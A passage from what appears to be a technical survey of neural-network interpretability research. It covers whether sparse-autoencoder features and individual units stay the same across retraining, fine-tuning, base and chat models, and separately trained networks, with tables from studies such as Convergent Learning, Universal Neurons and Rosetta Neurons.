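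(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The triangle violates this badly because the difference between its two codes is (1, 1, 1), which D maps to zero. The classical version of the condition covers every possible sparse code and is impractical to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues apply it only to combinations of features that arise in the data. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct well and see sufficiently varied data, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the features. While translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it.

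Their identifiable SAE modifies TopK by keeping the k entries largest in absolute value, so codes can be negative, and by penalizing violations of the length condition. A further variant refines the code in five steps instead of computing it in one pass. In artificial data with 4,096 true features, two runs of this variant almost always selected the same active features, with an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK. However, the artificial codes were negative half the time, which puts an ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

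Real activations gave different results. In this table, overlap again refers to the active features, and every SAE has 4,096 features with 40 active.

| Model | SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched features | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | Negative codes allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | Also with length penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
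| | Also with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | Negative codes allowed | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | Also with length penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | Also with five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two TopK runs share roughly 23 of the 40 features active for a token, although their dictionaries look quite similar. Allowing negative codes raises the shared number to about 31 in Pythia. The five-step encoder is almost perfect on artificial data. On both models, it has the lowest error but the least repeatable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem comes from optimization during training, since the encoder can clearly reconstruct better.

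The ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.836 for dictionary agreement on DINOv2 here, compared with 0.542 in Fel and colleagues' experiments on the same model. Fel and colleagues' SAE had 2,000 features with about 200 active. Paulo and Belrose found that more active features make a TopK SAE less stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues also report that stability depends heavily on the training recipe. An ordinary TopK SAE with fewer active features and more careful training might therefore provide a good part of the archetypal SAE's advantage.

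## What survives retraining and fine-tuning

The comparisons so far used a trained network with fixed weights and changed only the probe images, labels or dictionary. Further training on other data changes the weights, so a unit can start detecting something else while keeping its position in the layer.

### Splitting ImageNet in half

In the classic experiment, reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested whether layers trained on one set of classes also suit another. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network of AlexNet's design on each group. They then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network and froze them. They gave the layers above random weights and trained only those layers on B, repeating this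 for every n from 1 to 7.

A network trained on B in the ordinary way reached 62.5% accuracy. The copy could do worse if its frozen layers were too specialized for A's classes, or if cutting the network in two separated layers that depended on each other. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, which Yosinski and colleagues call co-adaptation, and new upper layers may not learn to work well with frozen lower ones.

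To separate the two effects, they built a control whose frozen layers came from network B, so the data never changed. If A→B is the network with layers from A, and B→B is the control, the total loss in accuracy splits into two parts:

acc(B) − acc(A→B) = [acc(B) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)]

The first bracket is the loss from broken co-adaptation, and the second is the loss from specialization. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. When the cut came after layer 3, 4 or 5, broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss. After layer 6 or 7, most of the loss came from specialization, and the control nearly recovered because the new layers had little to relearn. With seven frozen layers, the total loss was 8 percentage points.

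Random halves of ImageNet are very similar, with six or seven kinds of cat in each, so Yosinski and colleagues tried a harder split into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones. The drop in accuracy at the last copied layer rose to 25 points. The copied layers were still more useful than layers with random weights, which brought accuracy close to chance from the third layer on. But training with three random layers had failed to converge, so better settings might have helped.

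When layers copied from a network trained on A kept learning on B, the resulting networks did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points if at least five layers came from A. Extra training time explains little of this gain, because a control that trained on B for just as long was still 1.4 points behind on average. Something learned from A therefore survived 450,000 further training steps.

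The meaning of individual units may not have been what survived. Frozen units can't change, so the frozen copies show only how useful a layer is for new classes. The units in the other copies could change, but accuracy doesn't show how. The rotation test is another reason for caution, because new upper layers learned almost as well from a layer whose units had lost most of their concepts.

### How training data shape the detectors

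Zhou and colleagues found that, in the last convolutional layer, networks trained to recognize scenes in Places had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognize objects in ImageNet. They suggest this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting a stove or a bed helps to recognize a kitchen or a bedroom. Retraining a Places AlexNet from different random weights gave similar counts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

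The choice of probe dataset may contribute, though. Of Broden's 1,197 classes, 468 are scenes, and many of its object outlines come from ADE20k's scene photographs. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and if Broden labels them all "dog", a network that learns a separate detector for each breed is counted as detecting only one concept.

The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels. One reassembles shuffled pieces of a picture, and another predicts the sounds that accompany a video frame. Most had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to colourless photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour.

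Networks can develop object detectors without human class labels. Some appeared in the network trained to predict sounds, a task where recognizing people and cars is useful. Many appeared in a ResNet18 trained to write captions, although people wrote the captions it learned from.

These self-supervised networks all predate 2018, and all but one use AlexNet or a close relative of it, so their shortage of object detectors is weak evidence about newer models such as DINOv2. Stevens and colleagues examined DINOv2 features, but those features came from a sparse autoencoder, so they can't simply be added to a count of single units.

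### Following units through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training from a network's existing weights. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, and labelled the 256 units of conv5 before and after.

After fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, 139 units (54%) kept their concept, as did 135 (53%) in the other direction. The fine-tuned networks were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch but took less time to train.

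Many of the changes reflected the content of the new dataset. In the network fine-tuned on Places, two units that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which are common in Places categories such as pastures and corrals. Unit 15 of the same network first detected white dogs, then its top label changed to "white", then to "crystalline", and it finally became a waterfall detector. In the network fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has many images of dogs, several units became dog detectors.

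Zhou and colleagues found similarities between the old and new concepts in most of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places. White fur and falling water, for example, look somewhat alike. The two concepts had a similar shape in 47 units, texture in 31, colour in 18 and object type in 13. The other 8 showed no clear pattern. Fine-tuning apparently often keeps the low-level pattern that a unit responds to and associates it with something common in the new data.

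This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Many randomly chosen pairs of concepts would also share a shape, texture, colour or object type. The count of changed labels is uncertain too. The 139 and 117 units add up to the whole layer, so they probably include units that match no concept well, and a small change in activation could give such a unit a new label. Yan and colleagues found that just resampling the probe images often changed Network Dissection's labels, so some of the 117 units may have changed less than their labels suggest.

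### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat version

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers. Training a new SAE for every fine-tuned version takes a lot of compute, so it would help if the base model's SAE still worked on those versions.

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model also work on its chat version, using the middle-layer residual streams of three models. When the base SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B, the model predicted text almost as well as with an SAE trained on its own activations, although the base SAE needed more active features. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

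Both results exclude tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that begins a text. These make up fewer than 1% of tokens, and the SAEs failed on them. Fine-tuning Mistral's base SAE on 5 million tokens fixed the problem and made the SAE about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. In Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE didn't transfer at all. The weights of its base and chat versions differ unusually much, which Kissane and colleagues offer as the explanation.

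In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues extended the test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Their base SAEs had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. Switching from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. Both increases were very small in the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

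### Old features on new inputs

If the dictionary still fits, something else must explain the chat model's new behaviour. Galichin and colleagues propose feature drift, in which the chat model keeps the base model's features but activates them on different inputs or at different strengths.

To test this, they ran the same web text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens for which the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9. In a typical model, these made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then compared the sets of active features, F_base and F_chat:

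intersection ratio = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active features in each set, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues also checked that the SAE could still describe the chat activations at these tokens. They divided its squared reconstruction error by the squared distance between the chat and base activations and got 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. In a case study of how Gemma 2 2B declines harmful requests, they found relevant features that were already in the base dictionary but responded to such requests mainly in the chat model.

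The low overlap is partly a result of selecting tokens whose vectors differed, since an SAE should give different codes for two clearly different vectors. The overlap on the remaining 83 to 87% of tokens would show how widespread the drift is. An error ratio of 0.7 also leaves a lot undescribed, which could include a new feature.

Other kinds of adaptation also seem to reuse existing features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied versions of CLIP adapted by adding a few learned tokens to the input, with the original weights frozen. Most of the improvement came from new links between existing concepts and the task's classes. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of SAE features.

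Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite contrary evidence from earlier studies with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for the base and chat models. Those studies reported chat concepts with no direction in the base model. A base SAE is badly suited to settling this dispute because its dictionary contains only features learned from the base model.

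### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Reconstruction error depends on which vectors a layer produces, not on which inputs produce them. In the two-unit layer, (1, 0) stood for a snout and (−1/2, √3/2) for a wheel. If fine-tuning swapped their meanings, the old dictionary would reconstruct both vectors as well as before, but the feature labelled "snout" would fire on wheels.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a neat swap, but it does cause milder versions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet in several ways while keeping the original SAE fixed.

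| Version of CLIP | Variance left unexplained | Original features still active | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the activations | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on newly active features | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% |

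After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary's unexplained share was above 1, which means it reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would. When fine-tuning included a penalty on changes to the activations, the dictionary reconstructed them almost as well as in the original model. However, a third of the original features were no longer active, which can't be seen from reconstruction quality alone.

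The penalized versions were also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, so learning ImageNet didn't require such a drastic change to the representation. The last version in the table changes the strength of existing features more than it replaces them. The original CLIP mistook one picture of a pirate ship for a schooner, and its "schooner" feature was stronger than its "pirate ship" feature. Fine-tuning made the "pirate ship" feature the stronger of the two and corrected the answer, but both features stayed active.

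The percentages of surviving features probably overstate how much the meaning changed. This SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so a feature just above the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change. A weak feature that drops out also counts as much as a strong one.

A more direct test is to follow each feature separately. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues ran the same tokens through a base model and a fine-tuned one, applied the base SAE to both, and correlated each feature's two sets of activations. For Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the average correlation was 0.958 over about 1,000 features. These features kept nearly the same pattern of activation, even though the variance explained by the SAE fell from 68% to 58%.

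Features in Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned on Python code had an average correlation of only 0.39. The fine-tuned version had already been through chat training, so it was two stages of training away from the base model. Reconstruction failed completely, but about 10% of the features still had correlations above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues caution that these high correlations could be noise. If they aren't, some feature labels remain usable even when the dictionary can no longer reconstruct activations.

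The evaluation used text similar to what the sparse autoencoders had been trained on, so a feature that kept its old pattern there may still have changed on mathematics problems. It also didn't include a manual check of whether the features were still interpretable.

Comparing the raw activations can be just as misleading. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on several tasks, usually with 2,000 examples each. The table shows how similar the layer 22 activations and their codes in a fixed SAE were before and after fine-tuning, measured by average cosine.

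| Fine-tuning task | Activations | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The changes were smaller in earlier layers. At layer 7, the sentence task gave 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for codes.

Chopra concludes that the features change a lot despite high cosine similarity between activations. Part of this mismatch may come from a constant component shared by all activations. Suppose a constant vector accounts for 90% of the squared length of every activation, and the informative part is perpendicular to it. A cosine of 0.96 between two whole activations then means a cosine of only (0.96 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.6 between their informative parts. An SAE can absorb the constant part in its biases, so its codes would mostly reflect the rest. Adding random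 noise to the original activations, matched in size to the observed change, would show how much the codes change without any learning.

### Looking for new features

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from checkpoints saved while it was being trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They trained one SAE per layer on the pooled activations, so each SAE could include features that arose late in training, and each feature's index referred to the same direction at every checkpoint.

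Most of the change was in about ten features in a late layer. Features for arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and formula delimiters grew stronger, while features for the things and units mentioned in the problem grew weaker. When answers had to be in a particular format, adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored the format, so the features mainly control how the model presents answers it can already find. In a longer run of 2,000 steps, however, accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

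Du and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They also tested a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 school mathematics problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the starting model tried each problem 64 times, it solved every one at least once, which supports their interpretation. However, a new feature could still be missing from the shared dictionary if it fires too rarely to be included.

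## Matching single units between separately trained networks

Researchers can track channel 112, a dog detector, by its number through fine-tuning, but that number doesn't identify the matching unit in a second network that started from different random weights. To find out whether the second network also has a dog detector, they have to run the same inputs through both networks and look for a unit that responds like channel 112.

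### Four AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet using nearly the same architecture as AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random initial weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. The researchers recorded each unit's activations on the validation images, at every position of its feature map. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a unit with small activations can match one with large activations.

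They paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart and let several units share one. The second allowed only one-to-one pairs and chose the set with the highest total correlation. Both methods produced the same pairing for most units with a good match.

In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers and was 75% in the fifth. People could describe about three quarters of the fifth-layer units in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, so many describable units probably have no close counterpart in a second network.

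A unit may lack a match because the other network never learned its pattern, or because the other network divides the pattern among its units differently. Li and colleagues give the example of one network using six filters for faces where another uses five. To look for such cases, they trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from the units in another, with a penalty that favoured using few units. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units thus seem to cover the same subspace with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues later found much the same for unstable dictionary features.

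From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't explain why. The way the map was trained may be part of the reason, because a mild penalty lowered the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, even though a map without a penalty could have learned the same weights.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds, each with 98,304 MLP neurons. They correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four, regardless of layer, over 100 million tokens.

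With so many candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance. They therefore computed a baseline by replacing the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of them, which is approximately a rotation. The score for neuron i is its excess correlation, averaged over the other models m:

excess(i) = averageₘ [ maxⱼ r(i, neuron j of m) − maxⱼ r(i, random mixture j of m) ]

Like the rotation test for concept detectors, this removes any agreement that arbitrary directions in the same space would also show. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

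Only 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of neurons.

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind fires on one word or piece of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires on the letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to position in the text, to plurals, or to medical writing. Universal neurons usually stay off and occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning.

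Gurnee and colleagues also found a pattern across layers that was nearly the same in all five seeds. After the middle of the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a particular set of next tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. Networks can therefore share a general layout even when most of their individual neurons have no counterpart.

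*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off significantly raised the model's prediction loss.

### The Rosetta neuron procedure

The two GPT-2 studies and the AlexNet study each compared copies of a single design. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for matching units between convolutional networks and transformers, and between networks that recognize images and networks that generate them. The procedure has six steps.

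1. Run the same images through both networks. A generator takes random noise as its input, so the researchers let it produce images, record its activations as it does so, and pass the finished images to the recognition network.
2. Enlarge the smaller of two feature maps by bilinear interpolation until both have the same size. A transformer neuron's grid of patch activations goes through the same step.
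3. Compute the Pearson correlation between unit j of the first network and unit k of the second, over all images i and positions x:

r(j, k) = Σ (Fⱼ(i, x) − F̄ⱼ)(Gₖ(i, x) − Ḡₖ) / √( Σ (Fⱼ(i, x) − F̄ⱼ)² · Σ (Gₖ(i, x) − Ḡₖ)² )

4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's K nearest neighbours, meaning its K most correlated units. The 2023 experiments used K = 5.
5. To find units common to several recognition networks, match each of them with the same generator. Keep the generator's units that have a partner in every one.
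6. Group the generator's units that match one another, such as several units for edges, and treat each group as one concept.

Step 5 saves the work of comparing every pair of recognition networks, but it misses any unit they share that the generator lacks.

A small invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the result. Networks A and B have three units each, and the correlations between their units are as follows.

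| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

With K = 1, A1 and B1 match because each correlates most strongly with the other. A2 also correlates most strongly with B1, at 0.75, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 has no match. A3 and B3 correlate most strongly with each other, so they match even though their correlation is only 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would instead accept A2's pairing with B1 and reject A3's with B3. One-to-one pairing would match A2 with B2, at a correlation of 0.28. With K = 2, five pairs match, and A1 and A2 each match both B1 and B2.

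### About fifty shared concepts

*Rosetta Neurons* used five recognition networks and three image generators. Three of the recognition networks were ResNet-50s, one trained on class labels, one on captions (CLIP) and one without labels (DINO). The other two were vision transformers trained without labels, one with DINO and one to fill in hidden image patches. The generators were BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN. Each search used 1,600 generated images, often of a single ImageNet class such as a breed of dog.

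The search typically found about 50 concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as outlines, shading and skin tone. The search didn't require annotated images, so it could find patterns that Broden has no label for. Fifty is small for networks with thousands of channels, but each concept had to appear in every network compared.

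A generator can also show what a shared unit responds to. The researchers searched for inputs that made the generator's unit reproduce a given activation map, then compared the resulting pictures. One unit that might have been a hat detector turned out to respond to the colour red.

*Rosetta Neurons* also used the matches for image inversion, which searches for the input that makes a generator reproduce a given photograph. The search usually compares the photograph with the generated image using a measure of perceived similarity. *Rosetta Neurons* added a term that rewards similar activation maps in matched units, and tested it with StyleGAN-XL on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and LPIPS is a learned measure of visible difference.

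| Matches used to guide the search | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.99 | 0.48 |
| With the DINO ResNet-50 | 15.06 | 0.45 |
| With the CLIP ResNet-50 | 15.20 | 0.44 |
| With all five networks | 15.42 | 0.46 |

A rise of 1.43 decibels means about 28% less squared error. The matched units evidently carry usable information about where things are in an image. The experiment has no control that uses other information from DINO or CLIP, so part of the gain may come just from using a second network.

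### How the number of matches grows

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared only MLP neurons and set K = 1. The largest language models have over a million neurons each, and matching a pair of them took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

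For language, they paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ran about 10 million tokens through both. These families tokenize text differently, so they compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other into "un", "happi" and "ness", the researchers average the second model's activations over its last two tokens.

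For vision, the 2026 study paired three families of recognition models with diffusion models, using 50,000 generated images. The 2023 procedure had failed on diffusion models, which normally build an image over many steps. The 2026 study used versions that need only one step.

In both domains, the number of matches R followed a power law in x, the average number of neurons in the two models:

R = c · x^α

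The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so the share of neurons that are matched falls by about 60%. The share falls by 68% at 0.5 and by 50% at 0.7.

The power laws fit closely (R² around 0.99), but each curve is fitted to only three to six model sizes, and a two-parameter curve often fits so few points well. In a more convincing, controlled test, Dravid and colleagues compared two seeds of the same Pythia model at five sizes, with the same data and length of training.

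| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Matched share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 13% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

The exponent for the trained models is 0.68. The untrained ones have few matches and no clear trend, as do untrained models from the other families. The greater number of candidates in larger models therefore doesn't explain the growth.

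In a second null test, the researchers kept the trained models but shuffled the positions in one model's activations. This preserved each neuron's distribution of activations, but each correlation now compared responses to different inputs. The number of matches fell to between about 20 and 100, again with no trend, so real matches must depend on shared responses to the same inputs.

Even so, "matched" is a weaker claim here than "universal" is in Gurnee and colleagues' study. By their rule, about 460 neurons in Pythia-160M are universal, while mutual nearest neighbours give 3,156 matches in the same model. The nearest-neighbour rule has no minimum correlation, so some of its pairs may be as loosely related as A3 and B3. Gurnee and colleagues' rule is also stricter because it averages over several models. These differences make a percentage of shared units hard to interpret without knowing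 the matching rule.

Dravid and colleagues found 2,672 matches between models from different families, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, only 15% fewer than between the two Pythia seeds. The counts come from separate experiments, and the Pythia and GPT-2 models are both transformers of about the same size. Still, changing only the seed seems to account for most of the lost matches.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was an exception because its matches with diffusion models didn't rise steadily with size. Its training includes a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged across neurons.

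### Why some units match and most do not

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that under certain conditions every neuron should represent exactly one of the hidden variables that generate the data. The conditions include as many neurons as variables, non-negative variables and activations, and a preference for small activations at a fixed variance.

Suppose two independent variables z₁ and z₂ each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that carries z₁ alone has an average squared activation of 2, the variance plus the squared mean. A neuron that carries the mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average squared activation is higher, at 3. The mixture (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would average only 1, but it is negative half the time, and a rectifier can't output negative values. Two networks that both reach the lowest average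 squared activation possible under this constraint have the same neurons, apart from order and scale.

Large networks probably have to represent more features than they have neurons, and then this argument no longer applies. Dravid and colleagues' feature-isolation model covers that case. It ranks features by how much they help to reduce the loss and assumes that the importance of feature r falls as a power of its rank:

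w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r. In the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. A network with N neurons distributes isolation so as to

maximize Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, because making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than polishing one that is already clean. The budget is proportional to N because the total variance of the activations grows with the number of neurons.

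At the best allocation, a little more isolation must bring the same gain for every feature that receives any, so w_r / (1 + s_r) is constant. Solving for s_r gives

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

Here r₀ is the rank at which isolation falls to zero. Because the total must fit the budget, r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β). If a feature has isolation s in two networks and the interference in each is independent, the two neurons that carry it have a correlation of s / (1 + s). The number of matches, counted as features above any fixed isolation score, also grows as N^(1/β).

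With β = 2 and r₀ = 30, feature 10 has an isolation score of 8 and a correlation of 0.89 between networks. Feature 15 has a score of 3 and a correlation of 0.75, and feature 25 has a score of 0.44 and a correlation of 0.31. If a match requires a score of at least 3, fifteen features match. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles r₀ to 60, so thirty features match and the score of feature 10 rises to 35.

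The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β separately, and any exponent below 1 would fit some value of β, so the exponents alone don't confirm the model. In simulations, the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents, but the researchers had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated networks, so this shows that the procedure can detect such a pattern where it exists.

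### Selectivity of the matched units

A riskier prediction of the model is that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest do not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how unevenly each neuron's output affects the vocabulary. The score is near zero if the effects follow a bell curve and high if the neuron affects a few tokens far more than the others. It rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest.

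For vision models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that most activated a neuron and judged whether a single visual feature explained them. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. To check these judgments, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because top images can make any neuron look more interpretable than it is, the comparison between matched and unmatched neurons is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

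Part of the rise could be a selection effect. If selective neurons match more easily, the matched group becomes more selective as it shrinks, even if the neurons themselves are no different. However, selection alone wouldn't make the unmatched vision neurons less selective, since they would gain some of the neurons that narrowly failed to match.

Zhou and Klindt found the same association without dividing neurons into two groups. For each neuron in four vision models (two convolutional networks and two transformers), they compared an automatic interpretability score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons had better counterparts in all twelve directed pairs of models. The association was weaker in three small language models. It was also positive between the visual cortices of two macaques, but with only 58 and 110 recorded neurons,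 neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

### Filtering code with one neuron

As Pythia models get larger, code and mathematics make up a growing share of the texts that most activate matched neurons, exceeding their share of the dataset. Unmatched neurons show no such shift. This fits the isolation model, in which rarer features get their own neurons only when many neurons are available.

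Dravid and colleagues tested how specialized one such neuron can be. Among the matched neurons in Pythia-6.9B, they looked for those whose top contexts in the Pile, a large text collection, had been labelled as JavaScript by a language model, and chose the one that fired most strongly. They used its average activation to rank functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in six programming languages, and kept the top 16 million tokens, the size of the collection's JavaScript portion. For comparison, they made a second selection using an unmatched neuron chosen from the same layer by the same rule. They trained GPT-2 1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript.

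| Selection | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Pythia-6.9B also scored 0.98 when asked to name each function's language, but this took twice as long because it required running the whole network. A standard filtering method based on word sequences scored 0.83, even though it used JavaScript examples.

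The label held almost perfectly when the probe dataset changed, unlike most of the labels discussed so far. However, it belongs to a single neuron, picked as the strongest of its kind, and the comparison also rests on one neuron. A fair estimate for matched neurons in general would need many labels and neurons.

### Dependence on the inputs

A neuron that responds to JavaScript rarely fires on novels, so a search using only novels would probably miss its counterpart. Even a broad collection of text gives little evidence about rare features. If a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, a sample of 10 million tokens contains about 100 examples. When Dravid and colleagues varied the sample for one pair of models from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, the set of matches became steadily more stable. They chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and computation.

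The matches also depend on the kind of input. Matching units between two recognition models with generated pictures instead of real photographs gave about 93% as many matches, and the intersection over union of the two sets of matches was about 0.8. This means that for every 100 matches found with photographs, about 86 also appeared with generated pictures, along with about 7 new ones.

Zhou and Klindt tested their language models on single common words. Neurons that respond to context, such as a comma in the previous token, can't show their usual behaviour on isolated words, which may partly explain the weaker association.

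Correlation can also pair units that detect different things if those things occur together. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, matched units in StyleGAN-XL and a DINO network both fired where the tongue would normally be. "Tongue" is therefore the wrong label for what they detect, even though their activations match. Comparing pictures of dogs with and without visible tongues would show whether the units respond to the tongue itself or to the place where it normally appears.

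### Features spread over many units

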